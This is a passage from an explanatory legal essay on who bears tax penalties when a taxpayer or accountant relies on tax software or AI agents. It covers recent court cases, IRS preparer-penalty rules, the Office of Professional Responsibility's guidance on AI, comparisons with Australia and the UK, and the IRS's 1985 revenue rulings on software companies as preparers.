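Huang appealed within the IRS, but the agency counted the 2015 penalty twice, which raised the total to more than $153,000, or nearly $190,000 with interest. In August 2023 its appeals office removed $117,243.25, citing the "hazards of litigation" (the risk of losing in court). The remaining $36,495.50 was exactly 40% of the original total. She paid it with interest in February 2024 and later sued. Days before the hearing in May 2025, the IRS sent her a refund cheque for $13,018.90, which the government's lawyer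 advised her not to cash.

Huang argued that TurboTax was the competent professional that the *Neonatology* test requires, and that she had entered the right information and followed its answer. The IRS replied that she had not claimed to have entered complete details of every gift and had not asked a professional. It also cited *Spottiswood*, a 2018 case in which the same court rejected a TurboTax excuse. The judge pointed out that the court had decided *Spottiswood* at a later stage, while in Huang's case he still had to assume that her account was true and ask only whether it was plausible.

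The judge allowed Huang's reasonable-cause claim to proceed and dismissed her three other claims. She was inexperienced, the rule was obscure, TurboTax had given her a definite wrong answer, and she had acted quickly once she knew. He also noted a finding by the Taxpayer Advocate's office that the IRS eventually cancels more than two-thirds of these penalties. He did not decide that Huang had reasonable cause, or that TurboTax counts as a professional adviser.

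The ruling relies too heavily on *Olsen*. The judge cited it as deciding that good-faith reliance on tax software can be a defence, but Olsen had mistyped a figure, and the opinion in his case is not binding. Huang's facts are much stronger. By her account she typed nothing wrong, and she produced a screenshot of the sentence that misled her. Checking the return against her own papers would not have revealed the problem, because nothing on it was incorrect and she had never heard of the missing form. *Boyle* is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because she was mistaken about whether she had to file the form at all.

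A similar claim is going ahead in *Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Jinming Zhang's family in China gave her wedding presents worth $287,108 in 2017. She used TurboTax to file her tax return on time, but did not include Form 3520. She discovered the requirement the following year and filed the form that October. The IRS charged her the full 25% penalty, $71,777, which its appeals office later cut to $57,422.

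In May 2026 the court dismissed several of Zhang's arguments about the legality of the penalty. The IRS had conceded that her reasonable-cause claim should move forward, along with a claim about whether a manager had properly approved the penalty. That concession was procedural, and the IRS can still argue that she had no good excuse. Her background may hurt her case, because she had studied for a master's degree in accounting in Miami, returned to the country to take the CPA exam, and worked as an internal auditor for the Chinese government. A judge who considers education could reasonably expect more of her than of Huang, even though American rules on foreign gifts are very different from ordinary auditing.

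### Is a machine "a person"?

Huang's argument that TurboTax was her adviser conflicts with the regulation on accuracy-related penalties, which defines advice as a communication "setting forth the analysis or conclusion of a person, other than the taxpayer". An AI agent is not legally a person. On a literal reading, the agent's own analysis or conclusions therefore cannot be advice, however good they are.

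Probably no one chose the word "person" to exclude machines. The Treasury finalised its detailed rules on advice in 1995, and the notice in the Federal Register (1995) describes them as clarifying when taxpayers could reasonably rely on advice. The notice emphasises complete facts and sensible assumptions. The natural purpose of "other than the taxpayer" is to stop people from treating their own opinions as advice. A judge who sticks closely to the text may disregard this evidence of purpose.

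Some software output could count as advice from a "person" under US tax law, because a "person" can be a company and advice need not take any particular form. Somebody at TurboTax's maker presumably decided what to tell customers about gifts, and Huang received that conclusion through the program. Marr opposes excusing Olsen but accepts that the Tax Court could have treated tax software as professional advice, because companies design it to give customers accurate, personalised help.

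This reasoning is harder to apply to an AI agent, which composes a new answer for each user. The Taxpayer Advocate Service said in 2024 that tax companies' chatbots generally draw on tax law, official guidance and the company's own experience, and that accountants and tax experts review this material. But nobody at the company has reached a conclusion about a particular customer's home office. A developer could reduce the problem by having its agent apply rules that named experts had approved. A general-purpose agent that reasons its way to an answer would be the hardest to fit within the definition.

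The Tax Court has not been entirely consistent on whether tax software counts as a professional adviser. According to Marr, the court treated TurboTax as the adviser in Parker's case but rejected his defence with the line from *Bunney*. In *Lam* it held that the taxpayer had not relied on a professional preparer, and its 2026 ruling against the Beacoms is closer to *Lam*.

A taxpayer who relied on an AI agent and lost the argument about "a person" could still ask for relief, though without the most familiar form of the defence. The judge would no longer apply the special requirements for advice and would return to the general question of whether the taxpayer took ordinary care in all the circumstances. The regulation allows reasonable reliance on "other facts" as well as on professional advice, and the worker with the wrong wage statement did not rely on an adviser.

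### Putting an agent through the test

Suppose the taxpayer in the earlier example runs a business from home. The agent copied every figure correctly but deducted costs that the law does not allow, so her tax came out $15,000 too low. She wants the court to treat her like an accountant's client and apply the *Neonatology* test.

The AI agent's competence would be the hardest part to prove because, unlike an accountant, the agent has no licence. The taxpayer could offer the seller's accuracy figures, but they would help only if they measured legal judgement as well as correct copying. Good results on both across thousands of comparable returns might be better evidence of competence than a licence, which gives no error rate.

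The government would point to its warnings. RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026) quotes the IRS as telling taxpayers not to rely on AI for "complex tax questions" and to verify any calculations or information it provides. Under the regulation, reliance may be unreasonable if the taxpayer should have known that the adviser lacked the relevant knowledge. A developer's notice that the output is for reference only would strengthen the government's argument.

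The Taxpayer Advocate Service goes further and, according to the tax law firm Wood LLP, considers reliance on AI tax advice unlikely to be reasonable unless the taxpayer has checked the advice with a tax professional. That would almost eliminate the defence, because a taxpayer who does this is really relying on the professional. It would also require a second opinion, which *Boyle* does not require of people with human advisers. A defender of the stricter rule could answer that clients have more reason to trust an accountant than an AI agent, because accountants have passed exams and can lose their licences for bad work.

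The second part of the test, providing full and accurate information, should be easier to satisfy with an agent than with a human adviser. The Atayas could not show what they had given Packey, whereas the user of an agent may have a list of uploaded files and a transcript of her answers. The test is harder to apply if the agent never asked about something important. Under the regulation, the defence fails if the user withheld a fact that she knew, or should have known, was relevant. A person who does not know that the law treats two kinds of home office differently may not have withheld anything.

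The taxpayer must also have relied on the agent's judgement in good faith. If she asked the same question five times and used the only answer that allowed the deduction, a court would probably decide that she had already made up her mind. If the agent filled in the form without explanation, she may have seen only a total and no conclusion about the deduction, so it is unclear what advice she followed. A short explanation beside each uncertain item would help her check the return and later prove what she had relied on.

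Her evidence would need to include her instructions, the documents she supplied, the agent's questions and answers, and any warnings it displayed, all dated before she filed. She should also record which version of the product she used. TurboTax was still giving the same wrong answer about gifts when Huang's case came to court, so its wording was easy to prove. An AI agent may answer differently the next day, so asking it again during an audit years later would prove very little about what it originally told her.

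An accountant's client is better placed, even if the accountant used an agent, because as far as she knew she was relying on a licensed professional's judgement. Gray Reed notes that no court has yet decided whether relying on a CPA who uses AI meets the reasonable-cause standard. The government might argue that an accountant who only glanced at the agent's draft before approving it exercised no judgement for the client to rely on. That seems unfair to a client who knew nothing about it, since she would be punished for how her accountant worked.

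Even a court sympathetic to AI users might refuse to excuse mistakes that take no expertise to find. Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* argues that checking whether a legal citation is real and accurate is a clerical task, and that leaving it to AI is a failure of ordinary care under *Boyle*. The article is about tax litigation, and few taxpayers read court rulings, but the distinction between clerical and expert checks is still useful. If an agent justifies a deduction by citing an IRS publication, its user can find out with a quick search whether the publication exists, but she probably cannot tell whether the agent has misunderstood it.

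### Writing a rule for software

Judges have developed the law on software through cases with poor evidence, which has given taxpayers little guidance. In *The TurboTax Defense*, Mock and Shurtz (2014) criticised the courts for missing the chance to explain when a software user deserves an excuse. They wanted the Treasury to issue detailed guidelines or regulations. Such rules could settle whether a program's answer counts as advice and what records a taxpayer should keep, questions that Huang had to argue without a lawyer.

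Their other suggestions aimed to prevent the mistakes. They urged software companies and the IRS to work together to make tax software fairer and more effective, and called for a critical review of the informal partnership between them. They also proposed that the IRS consider offering to calculate people's tax. This could remove the need to rely on a private program for someone whose income already appears on forms sent to the IRS. It would help a person with a home business less, because the IRS does not know what she spent.

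*Tax Advice and AI*, by Soled and Galler, considers the same problem for generative AI and how Congress, the Treasury, the IRS and the courts should respond as more taxpayers base their returns on it. Soled and Galler observe that taxpayers used to choose between expensive professional advice and their own research, neither of which guaranteed protection from penalties. AI now offers guidance at little or no cost, which makes the policy choice harder. Denying an excuse to everyone who uses AI would fall most heavily on people who cannot afford an accountant, but a generous excuse would protect people who chose a free tool for a return that plainly needed an expert. It might also give them less reason to check the work.

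### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia has a clearer rule for people who hire a professional. Under its Taxation Administration Act 1953, a taxpayer who engages a registered tax agent and supplies all the relevant tax information is not liable to a penalty for a false or misleading statement that the agent makes. The protection covers ordinary carelessness by the agent, but not recklessness or intentional disregard of the law. An Australian in the Atayas' position would need to prove that the preparer was registered and have evidence of what she had given him, but she would not have to prove that he was competent.

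Under the Australian rule, a client can still qualify if a registered agent uses AI to prepare a return and then submits it. A person who uses an AI agent alone cannot qualify, because she has not engaged a registered professional. She has to rely on the Act's general exception for taxpayers who took reasonable care.

The United Kingdom puts more weight on the taxpayer's own conduct. Under the Finance Act 2007, a taxpayer may face a penalty for a careless error in a document that someone else submits for him, but he is not liable for what his agent did if he satisfies the tax authority that he took reasonable care to avoid the inaccuracy. The penalty for people who prepare their own returns also depends on carelessness or deliberate wrongdoing. A British user of an AI agent can therefore argue that she was careful without first proving that the agent was a professional or a person.

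Either approach could work for AI. The Australian one is more predictable but would need some form of registration or approval for AI agents before their users could benefit. The British one needs no new category but leaves the user to guess how much checking will satisfy an official. American law currently has both disadvantages, because the standard of care is uncertain and the definition of advice may exclude the tool she used.

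### When the IRS gives the wrong answer

The US tax code requires the IRS to cancel a penalty that results from its own wrong advice if an IRS officer or employee gave that advice in writing, in answer to a specific written request. The taxpayer must also have supplied adequate and accurate information and relied on the advice reasonably. Wrong advice over the phone does not qualify under this provision, though a taxpayer can still offer it as evidence of reasonable cause.

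The rule fits automated tools poorly. In 2024 the Taxpayer Advocate Service described the IRS's chatbots as giving users pre-defined answers. Such answers are in writing, and an employee may well have written or approved them, but the IRS could still object that they were general information and not replies to a specific request about the taxpayer's circumstances. If a future tool composed its own answers, the IRS could also object that no officer or employee had given the advice. Much the same problem arises over whether a private AI agent counts as a "person".

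The Tax Adviser's *A Risk Framework for AI Use in Tax Administration and Preparation* warns that people may treat a tax authority's AI output as authoritative. The most serious cases, it says, could lead to claims of estoppel, a legal doctrine that stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. American courts very rarely apply estoppel against the government, so a taxpayer misled by an official chatbot would probably do better to plead reasonable cause. She would have a stronger case than Huang, because the wrong answer came from the agency charging the penalty.

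## The case that the professional or business using the agent should answer

If the taxpayer in the earlier example hired an accountant who ran the AI agent, she chose only the accountant, who then chose the agent, decided which documents it would read and how closely to check its drafts, and charged her for a correct return. The argument for holding the deployer liable is that whoever makes those decisions and takes the fee should pay when the work is wrong.

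The accountant also sees far more of the agent's work than any client does. A taxpayer files one return a year and cannot tell whether a mistake in it is a one-off or an error the agent makes often. Crete's accountants corrected drafts for 7,000 returns in a season, enough to measure how often Tax AI was right.

A professional or business using an agent can also spread the cost of its errors across clients. Suppose a firm prepares 2,000 tax returns and 1% of them lead to a $3,000 penalty. The firm could add $30 to every client's bill to cover all 20 penalties, $60,000 in total, instead of leaving 20 clients to pay $3,000 each.

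Professionals also invite trust by presenting themselves as competent. Ryan Costello, a former US congressman who now runs a consulting firm, made this point in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026). He argued that a CPA who approves whatever an AI produces abandons the responsibility that comes with the licence. He was more worried about startups that use automated systems to claim complicated business credits and leave the business owner to face the audit. He asked the Treasury Secretary for rules on disclosure and human oversight, but gave no figures on how often such claims go wrong.

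### A thousand dollars a return

US law already penalises tax return preparers for some bad returns. Section 6694 of the tax code applies to anyone paid to prepare all or a substantial part of a return, with or without a professional qualification. If a return understates the tax because of an unreasonable position that the preparer knew or should have known about, the preparer owes $1,000 or half of what they earned for preparing the return, whichever is greater. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty rises to $5,000 or 75% of those earnings, according to the IRS's *20.1.6 Preparer and Promoter Penalties* (2024), a chapter of its staff manual.

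To count as reasonable, a position needs "substantial authority", or only a "reasonable basis" if the return disclosed it as doubtful. The Tax Adviser's *The Preparer Penalties of Sec. 6694 and Sec. 6695* (2017) cites a 1999 estimate by congressional staff that substantial authority means at least a 40% chance of success if the IRS challenges the position, and a reasonable basis at least a 20% chance. Tax shelter positions need a chance of more than 50%. A preparer can therefore lose an argument about the law without owing a penalty.

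Under the Treasury regulation reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.6694-2 Penalty for understatement due to an unreasonable position*, the preparer's firm is also liable, but only if its senior managers took part in the conduct or knew of it, it had no reasonable procedures for reviewing the position, or it disregarded its procedures through wilfulness, recklessness or gross indifference. A firm that sent an agent's drafts straight to clients would probably be liable for lacking reasonable review procedures, while one that reviewed the drafts properly and still missed an error would have a good defence.

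These penalties don't compensate the client. If the accountant in the example charged $800, the penalty would be $1,000, all of which would go to the government. The client could still owe her own $3,000 penalty, because the IRS manual tells staff investigating a preparer to consider penalties on both of them. Refunding the $800 would not reduce the accountant's penalty, because the calculation still counts a refunded fee as income.

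### Can an accountant blame the agent?

Preparers have their own reasonable-cause defence. It is strongest when the law was complicated enough for a competent preparer to get it wrong, or when the error was small and isolated. Good office habits, such as using checklists and comparing the return with the previous year's, also help. Preparers can't use the defence for an error that a general review of the return would have revealed, or for the same or similar errors on numerous returns.

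The rule on repeated errors could mean large penalties for users of AI agents. An accountant may misread a tax rule once, but an agent may repeat the mistake for every client with a home office. If that happened on 40 returns, the penalties would come to at least $40,000, assuming the position was unreasonable and the accountant should have known of it. That seems fair, because a firm with 40 similar returns has a chance to notice the pattern, while each client sees only one return.

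The regulation also lets a preparer rely, without verification, on advice or documents from another adviser or "other party" that the preparer had reason to believe was competent. An AI agent is not obviously a "party", for much the same reason that it may not be a "person" under the rules for taxpayers. Magnetic's customers have a better argument because its tax professionals correct each draft, so the accounting firm receives work from a company that has human experts and may itself count as a preparer. The IRS manual is narrower and recognises only advice from outside the preparer's firm, but it does not have the force of law.

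Even if a court accepted an agent as a "party", the defence would fail if the accountant should have known that the agent lacked relevant facts or that the law had changed since the advice. A model trained before a change in the tax code may apply the old rule unless the product supplies the new one. The accountant would also have to prove what the agent advised. The accountant would probably be safer relying on office practice, with records showing that the firm tested the agent and that someone reviewed this return in the usual way.

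### What the IRS expects of practitioners

The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which disciplines tax practitioners, published an alert about AI on June 24, 2026. The alert applied Circular 230, the existing rules for lawyers, accountants and others who practise before the IRS, without adding new duties. It left practitioners fully responsible for work they produce with AI.

Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* explains the alert. The duty of diligence requires practitioners to review every AI-created document thoroughly and verify its facts, citations and calculations before it reaches a client or the IRS. Competence now includes understanding how the AI system produces its output and where it tends to go wrong. Practitioners giving written advice may start from an AI draft but may not rely on its conclusions without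 checking them. If they cannot see how the system reached an answer, relying on it may be unreasonable.

The people in charge of a firm must set up procedures for training staff, protecting data, monitoring accuracy and vetting outside AI tools. They face discipline if, through wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence, they fail to take reasonable steps. Practitioners must also keep client data in secure systems approved by the firm, because federal law imposes civil and criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure of tax return information.

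The section on fees was the most contentious. OPR warned practitioners against billing for hours that AI had saved them and said they should pass the savings on to clients. The American Institute of CPAs and other groups raised concerns. According to The Tax Adviser, OPR's director later told the institute's tax conference that practitioners did not have to cut their fees simply because AI had made them more efficient, and promised more guidance.

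The IRS Advisory Council, which advises the agency's leaders, has since made recommendations on preparers' use of AI. They appear in its annual report of November 18, 2026 and cover professional responsibility, confidentiality and the use of taxpayer information, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Advisory Council Issues Annual Report With 33 Recommendations* (2026). The June alert is therefore unlikely to be the IRS's final position.

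For now, the alert from the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) is the clearest official support for holding deployers responsible. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* quotes OPR's view that final decisions "must always rest with qualified professionals". Taken literally, though, the duty to review everything thoroughly would use up much of the time that firms buy agents to save, and disciplining a professional does not compensate anyone harmed by the faulty work.

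Many taxpayers use preparers whom the alert does not cover. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that more than 85 million individual taxpayers, or 57%, used a paid preparer in fiscal year 2024. Some of those preparers have no credentials. Circular 230 generally does not apply to them if they only fill in returns, but the section 6694 penalties do.

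### Three cases that did not exist

A dispute over a restaurant's taxes shows how leniently a court may treat a professional who appears to have relied on AI. Peter Clinco, a lawyer who also ran a restaurant in Los Angeles, prepared his own tax return for 2015. The IRS decided that he had left out about $2.2 million of the restaurant's receipts and could not support $56,798 in depreciation on two rental properties. He died within months of the IRS's notice, and his widow continued the case.

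The couple's lawyer argued that the notice was invalid because nobody had signed it by hand. He cited four cases, but in *Clinco v. Commissioner* (Holmes, 2026) the Tax Court found that three of them did not exist as cited. There was no *Cacchillo v. Commissioner*, and the volume and page numbers he gave for it and for *Tefel v. Commissioner* each fall in the middle of an unrelated ruling. The court found a *Miller v. Commissioner*, but it was from a different year and did not discuss what makes a notice valid. The IRS listed the problems in its brief. In his reply, the lawyer cited *Cacchillo* again without explaining them.

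Judge Mark Holmes thought the citations were probably AI hallucinations but said he could not be certain from the record. He imposed no sanction and wrote that a bit of embarrassment was "enough for now". He noted that other courts had begun to punish lawyers more seriously for such citations and that the Tax Court had not yet done so.

The couple lost on most of the issues because courts had long ago settled that even an unsigned notice is valid, and because they lacked the evidence to dispute most of the income or support the depreciation. The false citations did not cause those losses. The case shows that a court will hold a lawyer responsible for a brief whatever tool helped to write it, but it is poor evidence that professionals compensate clients for harm caused by AI. Some of the tougher sanctions in OPR's alert, such as a default judgment, could hurt the client as much as the lawyer.

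Holmes later told Bloomberg Government, for its article *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers*, that the court wanted to "proceed gingerly". More than three-quarters of the court's cases involve people without a lawyer. He said these people have no professional ethics to violate, so the court would need another way to choose a sanction for them.

### An airline and a consulting firm

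Outside tax, at least one business has had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also gave him a link to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

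In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another.

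The decision does not bind other courts, and its facts were unusually simple. Air Canada wrote the policy that its chatbot got wrong, so it could easily have tested the answer. An accountant, by contrast, works with rules that Congress wrote and experts may dispute. But the tribunal's reasoning applies to any business that lets an AI system answer customers in its name. It would apply to the TurboTax guidance that misled Jiaxing Huang about her parents' gifts, although her agreement with the company might limit what she could claim.

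In July 2025 the Australian government published a Deloitte Australia report that contained AI-generated errors, including invented quotations from a judge and references to nonexistent reports. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee without a court ruling, as Current Federal Tax Developments recounts from the OPR alert. A refund may be fair when the client's main loss is the fee it paid for poor work. It does much less for a client who acted on the work. If the accountant in the tax example returned the full $800, the client would still have to cover $2,200 of her penalty.

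### Is an agent like an employee?

Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual reasons are that the employer profits from the work, controls how employees do it, and can insure against mistakes. An accounting firm is already liable to clients under this rule for its staff's carelessness. If the firm gives a junior accountant's work to an AI agent, it should arguably answer for the agent's mistakes too, for the same reasons.

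One difficulty is that vicarious liability requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care, so strictly it commits no wrong for which the firm could be vicariously liable. A court could get around this by asking whether a human who made the same mistake would have been negligent. Without a step like this, a firm might reduce its liability by replacing staff with software.

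Another difficulty is that employers are usually not liable for independent contractors' mistakes. TaxGPT's agent works in the accounting firm's own folders and tax program, much as a junior employee would. Magnetic's agents work under the direction of Magnetic's staff and deliver a draft, which looks more like contracting out. The firm also has less control over an agent than over a junior employee, because the developer can change how the agent behaves without asking the firm.

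Courts can often avoid the analogy. An accountant who approves an agent's return without a proper review is careless herself, and her firm is liable for that in the ordinary way. In *Moffatt*, too, the airline was liable for its own lack of care. Vicarious liability would matter most when everyone at the firm was careful and the agent still got the return wrong.

### Doctors, drugs and the RISE Act

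In the United States, the maker of a prescription drug usually meets its duty to warn about risks by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Lawyers call the doctor a learned intermediary. The doctor understands the warning, knows the patient and decides whether the drug is suitable. If the maker's warning was adequate and the doctor ignored it, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. An accountant stands in a similar position between an AI developer and a client. The accountant can read the developer's warnings, knows the client's affairs and decides whether to use the agent's draft. The comparison is weaker because the agent's warning may be less specific. A drug's label lists side effects found in trials, whereas a notice that an agent "may make mistakes"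 does not help an accountant find a particular mistake. The doctrine also covers only warnings and does not normally protect a drug maker from liability for a badly made batch.

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would go further. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model, including the instructions that shape its behaviour, and give professionals clear documentation of its abilities and limits. A developer would lose the protection for reckless or wilful misconduct. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

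The RISE Act would probably apply to a CPA using an agent on a client's return, but not to a taxpayer using one on her own return. The developer's documentation would help a careful accountant decide how to use the agent. If the agent still made an error that nobody could have foreseen from the documentation, the client could not sue the developer, so the accountant or the client would bear the loss.

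### What a small firm can check

Small firms may object that they cannot audit an AI model. They have no access to its inner workings and nobody who could interpret them. Even its answers can be hard to check. O'Bannon (2026) points out in *Opacity, Not Billing, Is the Real AI Risk Under Circular 230* that most general-purpose AI systems do not reliably show which statute, regulation or court decision an answer rests on.

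A firm can still test an agent by having it redo some of last year's returns, since the firm already has the source documents and the figures its accountants approved. But even if the agent makes no serious error on 50 returns, the firm can be only about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 6%. For a firm with 2,000 clients, that still allows for nearly 120 bad returns. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 returns without a serious error, and the firm might have to repeat the test after a big update from the developer.

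Large firms can test on that scale much more easily than small ones, so a rule requiring it of every deployer might push small firms towards a few big vendors or away from agents altogether. A more realistic duty would require a firm to try the agent on a sample of returns similar to its clients', choose a product that shows its sources, and look for repeated errors during the tax season. OPR's requirement to vet outside tools could mean something like this, although the alert doesn't specify a number of tests.

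Accountants may also object that they will take the blame for errors no review would have caught. The preparer penalty partly addresses this by excusing errors that a competent preparer could reasonably have made. But that test was designed for human mistakes. An agent might invent a plausible figure that no competent accountant would have made up, yet it could be as hard to spot in review as an ordinary slip.

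Whether a client can recover from the deployer depends on whether deployers are liable for every error or only for carelessness. American clients who sue their accountants for malpractice normally have to prove negligence. Under that rule, an accountant who tested the agent and reviewed the draft properly would owe nothing for a hidden error, and the client would bear the loss unless she could recover it from the developer. If deployers were liable for every error, the client could always claim from the accountant, but a careful accountant would have to pay for a fault in someone else's product. The arguments about choice and competence justify liability for carelessness. Only the argument about spreading the cost clearly supports making a careful deployer pay, and it supports making the developer pay equally well.

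### A client who trusted her accountant

The accountant's use of an agent could also affect the client's own defence against the $3,000 penalty. Neither the reasonable-cause rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) nor the court's three-part test for reliance on an adviser disqualifies an accountant for using software.

Her case could depend on what the accountant told her. If the accountant wrote to her that AI drafts each return and a CPA reviews it, she would have good reason to trust the result. If the accountant wrote that nobody checks the drafts, the government could argue that she was relying on the agent rather than the accountant. If the accountant never mentioned AI, the OPR alert should help her, because she could reasonably assume that a practitioner had done the review the IRS expects. Clients of preparers without credentials have a weaker case because they cannot cite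 Circular 230 and, like the Atayas, may struggle to prove that their preparer was competent.

Her defence also depends on the kind of mistake. If the agent misread the law and the accountant adopted its conclusion, she relied on professional advice and may well escape the penalty. If the agent left out an income form and the accountant failed to notice, she would probably have to pay, as Woodsum and Lovett did. She would then have to recover the $3,000 from the accountant. Her claim should be strong, because comparing the return with her documents is a basic part of an accountant's job.

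To prove either claim, she may need to know what the agent produced and what the accountant changed. A preparer who signs a return must keep a copy of it, or at least a list of clients, for three years. That duty does not cover the agent's drafts or the record of its steps, so a client who wants them should ask the accountant to keep them.

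## The case that the developer should answer

If an AI agent misapplies the tax rule on home offices, every user with a home office may end up with a wrong return. Taxpayers and accountants can correct individual returns, but only the developer can correct the agent for everyone. Supporters of developer liability argue that developers will spend too little on finding and fixing such errors if somebody else pays for the harm.

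Suppose one error costs 10,000 users $3,000 each in penalties, and $1 million of extra testing would have caught it. The testing would have prevented $30 million in penalties. But if the users have to pay those penalties, the developer saves $1 million by skipping the tests and loses only the customers who find out and leave. Few may leave, because the IRS can take years to question a return, and a user who is penalized has no easy way to learn that others were too.

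In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt offers another reason to look to companies. Someone who delegates work to a person can reward good results, monitor the work, and sue or fire the person for doing it badly. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with AI agents, which make decisions people cannot interpret and work at enormous speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability. Threatening to fire software has no effect, so the pressure has to fall on a company that can change it. An accounting firm can switch to another agent, but a taxpayer who used a general-purpose agent on her own has only its developer to turn to.

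### A program that missed a change in the law

In *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985), the IRS decided that an unnamed software company could be responsible for its customers' tax errors. The company sold a program for filling in 1983 tax returns, designed for people who did not know tax law. The program explained what to enter on each line, worked out which deductions and credits the customer could claim, and calculated the amounts.

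The program calculated depreciation, the deduction that spreads the cost of business property over several years. A 1982 law began requiring people who claimed a tax credit for buying equipment to subtract half of the credit from the cost before depreciating it. On a $10,000 machine with a $1,000 credit, they could depreciate only $9,500. The company forgot to update the program, which kept depreciating the full cost. A customer who used the program to fill in his return, without help from the company, therefore paid too little tax.

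The taxpayers who blamed TurboTax in court never proved a fault like this one. The IRS concluded that the company was a tax return preparer, even though none of its employees had seen the return, because it had put "substantive tax instructions" into the program. Those instructions determined how a tax rule applied to the customer's facts. Selling a program that only typed or copied figures would not have made the company a preparer.

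As a preparer, the company could owe a penalty if it had negligently or intentionally disregarded the rules. The IRS would consider the kind of error, how often it occurred, how much tax was at stake and how the company ran its office. The IRS excused the company from preparers' paperwork duties, such as giving the customer a copy of the return, because it was not involved in "the actual preparation of the return". That reason seems to conflict with calling the company a preparer, but it shows that the IRS cared about who had made the tax decisions, not who had filled in the form.

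The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-187* (1985) covers the same depreciation mistake, made by a computer firm that served accountants. The accountants sorted their clients' income and deductions on worksheets, and the firm's computer turned the worksheets into returns, which the accountants signed. The IRS treated both the firm and the accountant as preparers, because one return can have several. *Rev. Rul. 85-188* (1985) covers a farmers' credit cooperative whose computer service completed only the farm schedule. The cooperative was a preparer if that schedule made up a substantial portion of the member's return.

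### Forty years without a test case

A revenue ruling is the IRS's published view of how the law applies to a set of facts. It does not bind the courts, but the 1985 rulings still appear to represent the IRS's position. They were not among the five documents that the IRS's *Tax Return Preparer Penalties Under Sections 6694 and 6695* (2008) listed as obsolete when the government rewrote the preparer regulations. The IRS's staff manual, *Preparer and Promoter Penalties* (2024), still refers examiners to "various revenue rulings" on who counts as a preparer, though it does not name them.

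The 2008 regulations also keep the idea behind the rulings. A company can be a preparer without handling the return if its information and advice make completing the return "largely a mechanical or clerical matter". In the regulations' example, a payroll firm processes a client's employment tax figures and files the return. The firm is not a preparer if it uses no judgement about the client's tax, but it becomes one if it also advises the client on whether its workers are employees or independent contractors.

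The rulings' account of the penalty is out of date, because Congress replaced the negligence test with section 6694's test for unreasonable positions. The minimum penalty is now $1,000 a return, so a company whose program applied an outdated rule to 10,000 returns could still owe $10 million if it should have known the rule had changed.

No reported court decision appears to have upheld a penalty against a software seller based on these rulings. The IRS may have imposed penalties that tax confidentiality law keeps out of public view. But the lack of a public example after four decades of mass-market tax software suggests that the rulings have done little to discipline the industry.

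One possible reason is that the 2008 regulations focus on the one person in a firm who was mainly responsible for the mistaken position. An accounting firm can usually name that person, but at a software company, the employee who wrote the rule may never have seen a customer's return. The penalty also applies only when a return understates the tax. TurboTax's wrong answer about foreign gifts caused Jiaxing Huang to miss a form, but she owed no tax on the gifts, so the penalty would not have applied to TurboTax's maker.

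### From programs to agents

An agent sold for tax work fits the 1985 rulings well. Perplexity's product does at least as much as the 1983 program did. TaxGPT resembles the firm that served accountants, but the case for treating it as a preparer is stronger because its agent reads the source documents and enters the figures. In 1985 the accountants classified the income and deductions themselves. The accountant's tax program still does the calculations after TaxGPT's agent finishes, so the accountant, TaxGPT and the program's developer could all be preparers of a single return.

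A company that makes only the underlying model is harder to classify. The IRS asked whether the software company had given tax instructions in its program, but it also pointed to the tax decisions the program had made. In 1985 these were the same, because a program could apply only the rules its programmers had written. A model may treat an expense as deductible even though its developer never wrote an instruction about expenses. A court would probably excuse the developer if it focused on the instructions, but might not if it focused on the decisions.

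The developer would have another defence, because only someone who works for compensation counts as a preparer. A person who pays a monthly fee for a general assistant and asks it to prepare a tax return has arguably not paid for tax preparation. This defence is weaker if the developer advertises the assistant for tax work or charges extra for a tax feature.

The regulations also exempt some people who handle only part of a return and do not sign it. They are exempt if their part involves less than $10,000, or if it involves less than $400,000 and less than 20% of the taxpayer's adjusted gross income. If a taxpayer's adjusted gross income were $200,000, an agent that worked out only a $30,000 deduction for her would meet the second test, because 20% of her income is $40,000, but an agent that completed her whole return would not qualify.

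Confidentiality law applies further down the supply chain. *When Is Consent Enough?*, an article about tax data and AI, explains that a separate criminal provision covers contractors who receive tax information while programming, testing or maintaining tax preparation software. A company that supplied a model to TaxGPT might therefore have to protect a taxpayer's data without being responsible for mistakes in her return.

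A software company can be a preparer even though the Tax Court does not regard its product as a professional adviser. The two positions are consistent, because a preparer needs no qualifications, while the reliance defence requires a competent professional. Together they are hard on the user, whom the IRS can penalise for relying on the software's tax decisions even if it also penalises the developer for making them.

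### Suing over a $3,000 penalty

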